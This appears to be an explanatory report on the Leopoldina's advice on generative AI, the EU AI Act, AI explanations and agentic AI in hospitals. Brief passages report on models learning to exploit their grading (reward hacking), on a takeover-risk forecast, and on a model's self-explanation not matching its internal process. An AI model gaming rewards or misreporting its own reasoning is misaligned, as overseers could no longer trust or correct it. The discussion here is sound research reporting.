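# The Leopoldina on generative AI and AI regulation

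## What the Leopoldina is and who speaks in its papers on AI

The German National Academy of Sciences Leopoldina is a learned society in Halle, Saxony-Anhalt, founded in 1652. It became Germany's national academy in 2008 and since then has also been responsible for representing German science abroad and advising politicians and the public. Its papers on artificial intelligence deal with online platforms, text and image generators, health care and scientific publishing. Some of them give the Academy's own position, while others give the opinion of a few researchers whom the Academy publishes. A reader who sees only the name on the cover can easily confuse the two.

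The Leopoldina is a registered association with charitable status, funded mostly by public money. According to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025*, it received €13.801 million in basic funding in 2025, 80 per cent from the federal research ministry and 20 per cent from Saxony-Anhalt. This was the fifth year in a row without an increase. The total includes €1.625 million for two academies of younger researchers, the Junge Akademie and the Global Young Academy. Projects with outside funding added another €1.343 million. The Academy therefore advises the same governments that finance it. But they pay a yearly block grant rather than a fee for each paper, which gives a ministry less room to influence any one text.

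At the end of 2025 the Academy had 1,728 members from more than 30 countries, in 28 subject sections. A Senate of 39 people, most of them speakers of those sections, elects the twelve-member Presidium, which sets the Academy's strategy and is responsible for the quality of its advice. The president, who chairs the Presidium, is Bettina Rockenbach, a behavioural economist who took over from the climate researcher Gerald Haug at a ceremony on 21 February 2025. Thomas Lengauer, a computer scientist who sat on the Academy's first working group to touch on AI regulation, has been one of the four vice-presidents since September 2025.

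### How a topic becomes advice

The Academy's specialist committees, members or office usually suggest topics, according to the Leopoldina's *Policy Advice in Germany*, a web page last edited in May 2026. Occasionally politicians ask for a summary of what science knows about a question. The Academy then puts together a group from several disciplines, which can include non-members. It chooses people for their expertise and their ability to judge the state of knowledge across fields.

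The group normally also talks to people from business, politics, associations and interest groups, because the Academy believes this makes the options for action more realistic. These conversations also bring interested parties close to the drafting. As safeguards, contributors to statements and discussion papers must disclose conflicts of interest, and external experts examine each text before publication. A paper should also state the remaining uncertainties, the disagreements among scientists, and the aims and values behind its recommendations.

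How long the Leopoldina takes to publish advice depends on which of three bodies does the work (Leopoldina, 2023). A working group writes a detailed statement on one subject, which takes about one to three years. If one had started when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it might have delivered its statement only at the end of 2025. A scientific commission follows a broad field over the long term and can start working groups. A focus group meets regularly, watches current developments and can publish at short notice. The Presidium created the first four focus groups, including one on digitalisation, because the COVID-19 pandemic had shown a need for faster advice.

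### Five formats

The table compares the formats in which the Academy has published on AI. The "S7" in the last row stands for Science7, the group of national science academies of the G7 countries, which issues joint statements before each G7 summit.

| Format | Who writes it | Whose view it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Statement (Stellungnahme) | A working group of members and non-members, sometimes with partner academies | The Academy's, or that of all the academies publishing it |
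| Discussion paper | The authors named on the cover | The authors' own |
| Policy brief (Leopoldina Fokus) | Scientists whom the Academy brings together | Not specified in the Academy's description of its formats |
| Future Report (Zukunftsreport Wissenschaft) | Scientists whom the Academy brings together | The Academy's |
| S7 statement | The G7 academies, with one of them in the lead | The joint view of those academies |

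It is harder to establish who approves a paper than who writes it. The Presidium has general responsibility for quality, and external review is the rule, but the Leopoldina does not say in its description of the formats which body approves which kind of text. The last column shows the practical difference between the formats. The Academy says explicitly that statements and Future Reports reflect its positions, while for discussion papers it points to the named authors.

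Policy briefs fall in between. The Academy describes them only as short texts that explain current topics to political decision-makers from a scientific perspective. It has also been inconsistent in classifying one paper, on economic incentives for new antibiotics. The *Verwendungsnachweis 2025 zum Wirtschaftsplan institutionelle Förderung* (2026), the Leopoldina's account to its funders of how it used their money, lists the paper among the discussion papers, while the annual report presents it as the third Leopoldina Fokus. A single inconsistency proves little, but without an explicit rule it is safer to attribute a brief's recommendations to the brief itself, unless they are explicitly presented as the Academy's. This matters for AI because the Academy's advice on AI in health care was published as a policy brief.

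### Three authors in 2024, three academy organisations in 2021

Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg (2024) wrote their assessment of text and image generators, *Generative AI*, as individuals. Judith Simon is a philosopher who holds the chair of ethics in information technology in Hamburg. Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann is a professor of public law and the law of digitalisation in Cologne, and Ulrike von Luxburg is a computer scientist in Tübingen. Only von Luxburg is a member of the Leopoldina. According to a notice at the front, the ideas and recommendations in the series "do not represent a positioning of the Academy", and a discussion paper need not even represent a consensus among its own authors.

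The Academy was nonetheless closely involved. It published the paper, its staff edited the text and coordinated the work, and its conflict-of-interest rules bound the authors. All three also belonged to its focus group on digitalisation, according to the press release for the English edition, *Beyond simple solutions* (2024). In the same release, the Academy describes discussion papers as a way for scientists to put forward ideas flexibly and outside the formal working-group process. The three were thus writing on a subject within the remit of their standing Academy group, but they spoke for themselves. Citing the paper by their names is therefore accurate, whereas writing "The Leopoldina warns" would be wrong.

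The Leopoldina led the work on *Digitalisation and Democracy* (2021), a statement mainly about online platforms and public debate. It published the statement jointly with the engineering academy acatech and the Union of the German Academies of Sciences and Humanities, an umbrella body. The recommendations open with the names of all three organisations, so the institutions themselves are speaking here.

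Nineteen people sat on the working group. Its two spokespersons at the end were Johannes Buchmann, a cryptographer from Darmstadt, and Judith Simon, who in November 2020 replaced the political scientist Jeanette Hofmann in that role. Hofmann stayed on as a member. The others, roughly by field, were:

- computer science and engineering: Reiner Anderl, Elisabeth André and Thomas Lengauer
- law: Matthias Bäcker and Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann
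- media and communication: Andreas Breiter, Tobias Dienlin, Andreas Hepp and Barbara Pfetsch
- political science: Thorsten Faas and Michael Zürn
- philosophy, sociology, psychology and statistics: Lisa Herzog, Jörn Lamla, Martina Löw, Ralph Hertwig and Frauke Kreuter

The web page of the group behind the Leopoldina's *Digitization and Democracy* leaves out Breiter and includes Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist in Zurich who left the group in November 2020. Of the nineteen people listed in the printed statement, the page marks only four as members of the Academy: Buchmann, André, Hertwig and Lengauer. Membership is therefore a poor guide to whose view a paper gives, since non-members did most of the work on this statement of the Academy's position, and a member helped write a paper that does not state the Academy's position.

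Simon and Spiecker gen. Döhmann took part in both. In 2021 they helped draft recommendations that three academy organisations adopted as their own, and in 2024 they wrote under their own names on a related subject. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Hertwig co-authored a discussion paper on social media and young people in 2025. Fairly few people write on digital policy for the Leopoldina, and similar ideas can appear in papers of quite different standing without the Academy having decided anything in between.

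The Academy itself sometimes blurs the line between its own positions and its authors' views. Its annual report praises the social media paper as an outstanding example of how the Academy's advisory work can make public debates more factual, although that paper, too, gives only its authors' views. A second case concerns de-biasing, which means changing data, training or outputs to reduce systematic distortion against people or groups. Simon and colleagues argued that developers should not decide alone about such corrections, and that groups at risk of discrimination should take part in the discussion. *Artificial intelligence and society*, a September 2025 page on the Leopoldina's website, repeats this argument in very similar words without naming them. The Academy was evidently willing to make the argument in its own voice, though not as an official position, because the page belongs to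 a series of topic overviews for which it claims no such status.

### The main documents, 2021 to December 2026

- 16 June 2021: *Digitalisation and Democracy*, joint statement of the Leopoldina, acatech and the Union of the German Academies.
- 2024: *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, S7 statement before the G7 summit in Italy.
- 17 October 2024: *Generative AI – Beyond Euphoria and Simple Solutions*, discussion paper No. 34; English edition on 17 December 2024.
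- 12 May 2025: *Advanced Technologies and Data Security*, S7 statement under the lead of the Royal Society of Canada.
- 13 August 2025: *Social Media and the Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*, discussion paper, which touches on AI in passing.
- September 2025: web pages on artificial intelligence in the series "Topic in focus".
- 2026: policy brief on AI in health care, No. 8 in the Fokus series.
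- 2026: Future Report on scientific publishing.

Besides publishing papers, the Academy devoted its annual assembly in September 2025 to AI. On 1 October 2025 it held an online discussion on trust in generative AI, where Simon spoke with the Christian Democratic member of parliament Ronja Kemmer and the computer scientist Niki Kilbertus. Neither event produced an Academy position.

### The EU AI Act in outline

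The EU AI Act is the law that matters most for these papers. It sorts uses of AI by risk, which the Leopoldina summarises in four tiers. Spam filters and video games count as minimal risk and face no further rules. Chatbots and deepfakes, in the second tier, must meet a transparency requirement that lets people learn that a machine produced the content. High-risk systems, for instance in critical infrastructure, medicine, the courts or personnel decisions, require risk analysis, human oversight and close monitoring. The top tier consists of banned practices such as scoring people's social behaviour. On its page, the Academy describes strict licensing for high-risk systems, which overstates the procedure somewhat, because the Act lets the providers of many such systems carry out the conformity check themselves.

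Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can serve many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

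The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 21 May. The two had reached a political agreement in December 2023, which the Academy's web page mistakenly gives as the date of adoption. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 113 spreads its application over several years. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of such models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

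These dates limit how far the papers can serve as assessments of the Act. The joint statement of June 2021 appeared two months after the Commission proposed the law. When Simon and colleagues found in October 2024 that the Act and other laws dealt with many of the risks insufficiently or not at all, the Act was in force, but its first bans were still more than three months away. Simon and colleagues could therefore assess the text of the law but not its enforcement.

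## The case that existing law misses the risks of generative AI

The Academy's argument that the law lags behind technology began with social media. *Digitalisation and Democracy*, the joint statement of June 2021 by the Leopoldina and its two partner organisations, examines how platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok choose what each user sees, which the academies call "curation". Newspaper editors choose by professional criteria such as topicality and political relevance, whereas platform algorithms mostly choose what a user will probably react to, because the operator sells advertising and wants people to stay. The academies argue that platforms have become infrastructure for public debate, so commercial operators without democratic legitimacy should not set the criteria alone.

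On its 2025 web page about AI and society, the Leopoldina describes the 2021 statement in blunter terms, as a criticism of algorithms that put commercial content ahead of independent information. The statement's complaint was slightly different: selecting content for the attention it attracts can bring the wrong things to the top whoever produced them, including unpaid posts by ordinary users.

The academies did not expect competition to solve the problem. A platform becomes more useful as more of a person's contacts join it, and someone who leaves usually cannot take years of posts along. Since November 2020 German media law had obliged large platforms to disclose how they rank journalistic content, but it set no standards for ranking what users themselves post. The main recommendations were:

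- Platforms should pay for an independent body of state, civil-society and user representatives with binding powers over the principles of curation.
- Platforms should publish those principles, and users should be able to demand a review of single decisions such as deletions.
- Researchers should get access to platform data, with an independent body ruling on their requests.
- Public broadcasters should be free to publish press-like texts online, which German law prohibited.
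- Organisations that support victims of online abuse should be able to go to court themselves.
- More research should go into explainable and fair AI algorithms.

In *Our report pleads for new laws* (2021), an interview for the Leopoldina's newsletter, the working group's co-speaker Johannes Buchmann compared the proposed supervisory bodies to Germany's broadcasting councils. The working group had limited evidence for such an ambitious proposal. It conceded that research could hardly establish a causal link between digitalisation and the state of democracy, that many studies came from the United States, and that political advertising aimed at individual users had so far played an insignificant role in Germany. It replied that a lack of evidence does not prove a lack of effect, since platforms withhold the data. This is a good reason to give researchers the data, but a weaker reason to give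 a new body binding powers over what platforms show.

The recommendation on explainable algorithms is directly relevant to generative AI. The academies pointed out that a person denied a loan needs a different explanation from an expert testing the bank's software for illegal discrimination. They trusted research to supply both. Three years later, two members of the working group returned to the loan example and were much less hopeful that it would.

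### De-biasing as a political choice

Simon and colleagues begin their 2024 paper by explaining how a text generator works. It learns from huge amounts of text which word is likely to come next, so it can produce a sentence that sounds right but is false. Companies then build such models into products the models weren't specifically prepared for. The paper cites work in Brazil, China, Estonia and the United States on applications that support judges or even make decisions for them. Unless developers take great care, such a tool will reflect the values and prejudices of its training data, much of which comes from the internet, rather than the values of the legal order.

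The authors call AI "conservative" because a system trained on data from 1950 would still decide by the standards of 1950 in 2024 unless someone intervened. But intervention has its own problems. When asked for pictures of the founding fathers of the United States, who were all white men, Google's assistant Gemini produced people of different skin colours and genders. The same intervention might suit an advertising campaign. Which picture is right depends on the purpose and on values, and the authors conclude that no general rule can settle it. Leaving the data uncorrected is also a choice with political consequences.

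The choice of a fairness measure is political too. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in group A but only 50 in group B would repay it. If a bank could predict this perfectly and lent to exactly those 130 people, every reliable borrower would get a loan, but the approval rates would be 80 and 50 per cent. If the bank instead approved 65 people in each group, the rates would be equal, but it would turn away 15 reliable borrowers in group A and lend to 15 people in group B who would default. Each rule is fair by one common standard and unfair by another, and there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

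The authors therefore want groups at risk of discrimination to take part in such decisions. They do not say who would represent these groups or what should happen if the groups disagree. EU law has instead removed an obstacle for developers who want to correct bias, but left the decision to them. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows more companies to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The legislators added that this permission does not oblige companies to do so.

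### How an explanation can mislead

After a bank's AI model rejects an application, a second program can construct a post-hoc explanation, for example that Mr Schmidt is too old and earns too little. Customers will take this as the reason for the decision, but according to Simon and colleagues, the decisions of a complex neural network have no such reason. The second program looks for a plausible explanation, and different methods, each technically sound, often produce quite different ones.

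Even when a rule is very simple, two methods can explain the same decision differently. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who is under 65 or earns more than €2,000 a month. Schmidt is 68 and earns €1,500, so the bank refuses him. One method might find that he would have received the loan at 64 and give his age as the reason. Another might find that €2,100 a month would have been enough and give his income. Both explanations are correct, but neither gives the whole rule. The bank could show Schmidt this rule, but it couldn't do the same with a neural network, where thousands or millions of numerical values interact in ways nobody can put into a sentence.

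*Generative KI*, the German original (Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg, 2024), is more precise on this point than the English translation. It denies only that there is "one true" reason for a decision, which is more defensible than saying that a decision has no real reason.

The second half of the argument concerns abuse. A bank could combine a model that discriminates with an explanation program that always produces unobjectionable reasons. It might reject Schmidt because of his origin but tell him the reason was his income. In the German text, the authors say that even extensive external technical testing cannot reveal whether an explanation is meaningful or manipulated. They rely on a 2022 conference paper that von Luxburg co-wrote, so this is her own field of research. This matters for the law because an explanation that nobody can check is of little use in a dispute.

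Asking a language model to explain its output does not help either, because it generates the explanation like any other text, by what is statistically plausible. For uses that require transparency, the authors recommend simpler methods that people can read directly, such as decision trees, even if the results are poorer. This works for loan decisions but not for writing or summarising, which a decision tree cannot do. For those tasks, the advice amounts to extreme caution or doing without AI.

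One of their claims has held up less well. They wrote that no technique could trace which parts of the context had led a language model to a particular text, and that it was hard to imagine one. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which they traced intermediate steps inside a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done this, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. Its explanation did not match the part of the real process that the researchers had found, which supports the Leopoldina's warning about self-explanations. The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

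Progress since then has been uneven. Lindsey wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, but that translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. "Hard to imagine" was therefore too strong. But the German text refers to tracing the context "from the outside", and Anthropic's researchers have full access to their own model, which a rejected borrower or a court-appointed expert usually does not.

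### Who checks the summary of a trial record?

Human oversight is the usual solution when a machine's results cannot be explained. Simon and colleagues consider this approach for an AI system that summarises the records of a large criminal trial. Somebody has to read the records to check the summary, which takes up the time the court wanted to save, but without that check the oversight is only a formality.

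The argument is strongest for omissions. If a system gives a page number for every sentence in a summary, a clerk can quickly check what the summary says, but those page numbers won't help the clerk find a witness it left out. Where an omission would do little harm, spot checks can preserve much of the gain from using AI, so the authors' dilemma applies more to criminal trials than to office work in general. The authors themselves accept AI for tasks such as turning keywords into an email, where users easily notice mistakes.

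Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as an attempt to de-bias human oversight. A judge who is aware of the bias may be more careful but still has no more time to read.

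The Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk has the same problem. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies software that drafts judgments as high-risk, but not a tool that only searches evidence or puts events in order. A system that summarises or selects the key arguments from a hearing may be high-risk. For health benefits, the Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a handler who does this saves little time, and if the handler skips the reports, that reason for the exemption no longer holds. The Commission's exemption for AI summaries of conversations the case handler attended is more convincing, since the handler can check these from memory.

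### Four kinds of deception

Simon and colleagues see deception as a core problem of generative AI and distinguish four kinds of it:

- **About the other party.** People may not know that they are talking to a machine. This matters in customer service and far more in psychotherapy.
- **About abilities.** People attribute understanding and empathy to a chatbot even when they know what it is. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple conversation program.
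- **About the product.** A faked voice can defraud relatives, and a faked image can mislead a court. The authors mention election campaigns in Slovakia, the United States and the EU.
- **About where information comes from.** A search engine used to lead to a page that already existed. With generative AI built in, it may write a new answer, and users often cannot tell the two apart.

The last kind is the least familiar and perhaps the most common in daily use, because it can happen without anyone trying to deceive. A person looks something up and receives a sentence that nobody has written or checked. The authors expect the confusion to grow because companies now put generators into PDF readers, email programs and office software.

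The paper's four other problem areas concern power and control. Companies and authorities can use AI to draw conclusions about people without their knowledge, which leaves them unable to defend themselves. Many products depend on the same few foundation models, so an error or prejudice in one model can spread unnoticed to every product built on it. Because many companies are involved between training and use, it is hard to say who is responsible for a result, especially where people can no longer change the machine's decision.

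The authors are divided on openness. Open-source models are easier to inspect and harder to withdraw, but they also help people who want to mass-produce hate comments. The authors cite AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, as an example of the danger of closed systems, because Google DeepMind withheld its code in May 2024. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use that November, before the English edition appeared. The authors think the existing arrangement, seemingly free access to opaque commercial systems, is probably the worst of all.

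### What the AI Act covers

Simon and colleagues conclude from these seven areas that many of the risks are "either not at all or only insufficiently addressed" by the AI Act and other laws. In a footnote, they name the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Data Act, copyright law and the procedural law of public administration. They do not go through the Act article by article, so readers cannot tell which risks they consider wholly uncovered. The Academy's newsletter presents their view with a small qualification, that the laws do "not yet" deal with the dangers sufficiently.

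Article 50 is the relevant provision on deception. It has applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission), though tools already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (EM Law, 2026). The table compares the paper's four kinds of deception with the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

| Deception about | Duty | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| the other party | Providers must ensure that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Little, apart from an exception for some law-enforcement systems |
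| abilities | None | Nearly everything, since users overestimate chatbots even when they know what they are |
| the product | Providers must mark output in machine-readable form; users of deepfakes in the Act's sense must disclose them | Fraudsters will not comply, and reviewed text under editorial responsibility needs no label |
| where information comes from | Only the general marking duty | A mark on the whole answer does not separate retrieved facts from invented ones |

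The loan example falls under the stricter rules for high-risk systems because the Commission classes software that scores people's creditworthiness for consumer loans as high-risk. Under *Article 86*, Schmidt could demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. To do that, the explanations would have to be true, but Article 86 does not prescribe any way of testing whether they are. A bank could comply honestly by using a model that people can read, but it could also pass on whatever explanation a post-hoc program produces. The paper's criticism is convincing here because the law relies on a technique that there is good reason to distrust.

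The duties for general-purpose models address part of the infrastructure problem. Providers must give companies building on their models information that should help those companies trace an error to its source. Ordinary users do not receive this information, and the duties do not prevent a whole industry from relying on one model. The public summary of training content, for which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a template, gives authors and artists some idea of what a provider used. It does not provide the compensation that Simon and colleagues find lacking.

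"Only insufficiently" is therefore a fair description of how existing law covers most of these risks. "Not at all" fits only exaggerated beliefs about what chatbots can do, dependence on shared models, and the question of who decides on de-biasing. An AI law may also be unable to close some of these gaps. For example, a labelling rule would not stop a criminal from using a cloned voice, and police and criminal courts already deal with fraud.

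The Leopoldina itself is more reserved about the Act. On its web page, it says the Act could set a global standard, but it also reports critics' fear that bureaucracy will hinder innovation and says it is unclear how consistently and effectively the EU can implement the rules. It is firmer on copyright law, which it considers in urgent need of revision.

### The "pseudo debates"

Simon and colleagues want to concentrate on risks they consider real and urgent. They ask readers not to be distracted by "pseudo debates", such as those about the end of humanity through AI, the dissolution of the labour market and the alleged consciousness of chatbots. Their reason is that AI systems currently recognise patterns in data and recombine them without any understanding.

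Even if this is true, it does not settle the first two debates. An AI system can replace a translator or escape its operator's control without understanding anything in the philosophical sense. Both depend on what the system can do, and AI capabilities have changed a great deal since 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard tasks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. One can still call this recombining patterns, but that description then reveals little about the limits of such systems.

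On its 2025 web page, the Academy described fears of mass unemployment as exaggerated and thought it more likely that the skills people need would change. In November 2026, Axios reported in "1m+ missing jobs" that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, citing a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The researchers attribute the gap to people whom companies never hired and name AI as a possible cause. The figures do not refute the Academy's view, since nobody has established how much of the gap is due to AI.

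Warnings of catastrophe also come from people who build these systems. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's "'Sock puppets'". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. Models need not be conscious to do this, so their lack of understanding does not rebut his forecast, though other experts may reject it.

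The authors' best reply is that present harms should take priority. Rejected borrowers and defendants need protection now, whatever happens in three years, and legislators have limited time. Companies may even welcome a debate about distant dangers if it draws attention away from their present products. The authors also wrote "currently", and never claimed that the technology would stand still. All this justifies their choice of subject, but not the word "pseudo". In their own section on the control deficit, they argue that people cannot reliably trace, reproduce or monitor what AI systems decide, and those who fear a takeover start from much the same observation.

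## The case for making AI easier to use in hospitals and research

Researchers writing for the Leopoldina in 2021 and 2024 mostly worried about what digital technology does to people when the law is too weak. But in medicine, the Academy has published the concern that patients will suffer because the law makes AI too hard to use. Its policy brief *Agentische KI im Gesundheitssystem* (June 2026) deals with agentic AI, which pursues a given goal by planning steps, using software tools and acting within set limits.

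The Academy's Focus Group on Medicine discussed the subject in January 2026 and finished the text on 29 May, with help from five other experts. All thirteen contributors are professors, and ten are members of the Leopoldina. They attribute two of their central judgements to "the authors" rather than to the Academy.

### What an agent would do after a heart attack

Conventional medical AI receives an image or a set of measurements and returns an assessment. An agent usually has a large language model at its core and, according to the authors, works in four steps:

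1. **Goal.** The user gives the agent an overall aim.
2. **Plan.** The agent breaks the aim down into logical steps.
3. **Execution.** It carries out the steps with external tools, which it reaches through programming interfaces.
4. **Feedback.** If something goes wrong, it changes the plan and evaluates it again, or in special cases hands the matter over to staff.

In the paper's main example, a patient arrives in the emergency department with a suspected heart attack, and staff record an ECG and blood values. Conventional AI recognises the heart attack and estimates the risk, but the doctors and nurses decide on the treatment, coordinate it and organise the aftercare themselves.

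An agent would go on to alert the responsible team, check whether the team is available and propose a treatment that follows the medical guidelines. Meanwhile, it would document the findings and monitor the patient's vital signs for complications. If the team were busy, the agent would use that feedback to find another solution instead of waiting. After the emergency, it would arrange check-ups, changes in medication and rehabilitation in consultation with the doctor. If the recovery did not go as expected, it would prepare a change of treatment for the doctor to approve.

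The example is more cautious than the paper's definition of agentic AI as AI that makes its own decisions. The doctor still approves changes of treatment, and the agent mainly decides whom to alert, what to record and when a reading is worrying. Those decisions can be dangerous too. If the agent overlooks a complication and alerts no one, the doctor has no proposal to check.

The heart attack and a second example, about breast cancer, are imagined cases, not reports from hospitals that have tried this. The paper predicts considerable savings without cuts in services but gives no figures.

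### Why the authors want different rules

Germany has too few medical staff, an ageing population and a great deal of medical paperwork, and the paper predicts that care will get worse without reform. AI agents could take over scheduling, documentation and parts of the treatment process. Few people would dispute the shortage, but it is a reason to make AI easier to use only if agents save more work than they create. Somebody has to install and maintain them and check their proposals, and the paper does not estimate how much work that would be.

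They also argue that leaving data unused harms patients. A model trained on too few people may work best for common diseases and privileged groups. In certain situations, they write, the risk of worse care from not using data can outweigh the risk of misuse or a leak. This is the strongest part of their case, because people debating data protection can easily overlook the harm from not using data. But they do not name the situations. A leaked psychiatric record and a missed drug interaction are different harms, often to different people, and a legislator would need to know which data and uses are at stake.

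More controversially, the authors believe that Germany structurally puts data protection before the protection of health. They point to inconsistent data-protection practices, separate rules at state, federal and EU level, and a German interpretation of the GDPR that many consider especially strict. Most of this shows that the system is disorderly, not that its priorities are wrong, since sixteen different state rules could all be lenient. The authors also write that science cannot resolve the conflict between patients' control over their data and fairness in health care, and that politicians must decide. By that standard, their own view that the present balance is wrong is a political judgement, even if doctors have useful experience to contribute.

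From these premises they derive several recommendations:

- Legislators should unify and simplify the rules and write specific ones for health care.
- Supervisory authorities should advise developers and hospitals as well as police them.
- The law should settle what an agent may access and who answers for its actions, without adding complex approval procedures.
- A human should keep the final decision, especially on medical questions.

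Early advice from an authority could keep a hospital from abandoning a lawful project out of fear or building an unlawful one. But giving advice takes staff, and officials who helped design a system may be reluctant to find fault with it later. Separate teams for advice and enforcement could reduce this problem, which the paper does not discuss.

Because American companies dominate the market, they also want an industrial policy that includes regional centres of expertise, partnerships between university hospitals and industry, and early venture capital. They want Germany to develop its own foundation models, trained on medical data, to make hospitals less dependent on foreign suppliers. But a German model shared by most hospitals could spread errors, the same risk that Simon and colleagues saw in foundation models in general.

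### Responsibility, lost skills and cyberattacks

The Leopoldina paper also raises serious objections to agentic AI. Agents can draw wrong conclusions or set the wrong priorities, with grave consequences for patients. It is unclear whether the hospital, the manufacturer or the doctor who approved the agent's proposal would then be responsible. The paper calls for lawyers and legislators to clarify this but does not propose an answer.

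Keeping the final decision with a human does not solve the problem by itself. A doctor who approves dozens of proposals in a shift may be liable for decisions the agent in effect made. Checking each proposal thoroughly would take up much of the time saved, as Simon and colleagues argued about court records. It is also hard to say which decisions are medical. An agent that only schedules appointments still decides who has to wait, which is dangerous for some patients.

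Deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise, makes this harder. The authors recognise the contradiction in expecting agents to make up for missing medical skills while medical staff remain responsible for what the agents decide. They recommend better training and more digital skills. But knowing how the software works does not replace practice in reading an ECG. Hospitals would probably have to let doctors handle some cases without the agent, which would again take time.

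Cyberattacks become more dangerous when software can act. An attacker who manipulates a conventional program can cause a wrong reading, which a doctor may notice, but one who takes over an AI agent might be able to suppress an alarm or alter a treatment plan, because the agent has access to the systems involved. The paper mentions manipulated data, compromised agents and attacks on the communication between AI systems, and it calls for new security concepts. Its recommendations are quite detailed on funding and data law, but the only one on security is for a resilient digital infrastructure, with no security test for agents before hospitals use them.

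The brief begins by calling for quick development and nationwide use of AI. It later describes research on how people and AI work together in everyday clinical practice as indispensable. If that research is to influence what most hospitals buy, trials in a few of them would have to come first.

Two contributors disclosed ties to companies in this business. Frederick Klauschen, a pathologist in Munich, co-founded and advises Aignostics, which develops AI-based diagnostics for pathology, one of the fields the brief lists as promising. Alexander Meyer, who works at the Charité hospital and the German Heart Center in Berlin, is the founder and managing director of Ascléa, which develops and sells software and AI for health care. Such companies could benefit from the venture capital, start-up support and simpler rules that the brief recommends.

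Disclosure lets readers take these interests into account, but the group is still unbalanced. Most of the other contributors work in university medicine, which would take part in the proposed partnerships. The group includes a law professor, Dirk Heckmann, and a medical ethicist, Claudia Wiesemann, but nobody listed as a representative of patients, nurses or data-protection authorities. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want a second opinion on the claim that data protection has too much weight, since most of the people making that claim work where the data would be useful.

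### AI against fake papers

The Leopoldina's press release *Zurück zur Kontrolle durch die Wissenschaft* (2 December 2026) presents the Academy's newest Future Report, on reforming scientific publishing. The working group's spokesperson, the evolutionary biologist Diethard Tautz, complains that publishers' business interests increasingly determine how science is published, and that the number of papers and citations counts for more than the papers' quality.

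Businesses known as paper mills mass-produce articles that only look scientific, pretend to have checked their quality and place them in dubious journals. They then sell the authorship to researchers who need publications for their careers. AI helps paper mills produce more articles, and it can make exaggerated or invented results more convincing.

The Academy nevertheless recommends AI for detecting fakes, under transparent rules that scientists set and control. Reviewers could also use AI to check whether a manuscript meets formal criteria, which would leave them more time to judge the science. Kuznetsov, Reinhart and Pulverer (2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz*) had also discussed, at a press briefing two months earlier, how AI burdens scientific publishing and could relieve it.

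A paper mill can run its articles through a detector and revise them until they pass, and disclosing the detector's criteria makes this easier. But an honest author whose paper the detector wrongly flags needs to know those criteria to contest the result. It would be safer to treat a flag only as a reason for an editor to investigate. Formal checks are less risky, since an editor can quickly confirm that a cited article does not exist or that a declaration is missing.

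The Academy's other proposals would give researchers less reason to buy fake papers, because careers would depend less on the number of articles they publish. The Academy proposes that universities should not require a minimum number of publications before someone submits a doctoral thesis, and that the number should not decide appointments or grants. An international register would let researchers prove their work as reviewers and editors, so that it counts for their careers. These changes would probably do more to reduce fake papers than any detector, but only if many universities and funders adopted them together.

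### What AI has changed in research

The Academy's examples from research are more concrete than those from hospitals. Leopoldina's *Artificial intelligence in research*, a web page of September 2025, describes a "virtual laboratory" at Stanford University where scientists worked with several specialised AI agents. The agents exchanged information with each other, while the scientists guided them and could intervene. They designed 92 nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, against the coronavirus. Two of these were more effective than earlier nanobodies against recent variants and still worked against the original virus.

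Two successes out of 92 can be a good result in a laboratory, because researchers can test the candidates and discard those that fail before any patient is involved. The same rate would be terrible for treatment decisions, so agents are easier to justify in the early stages of research than in an emergency department.

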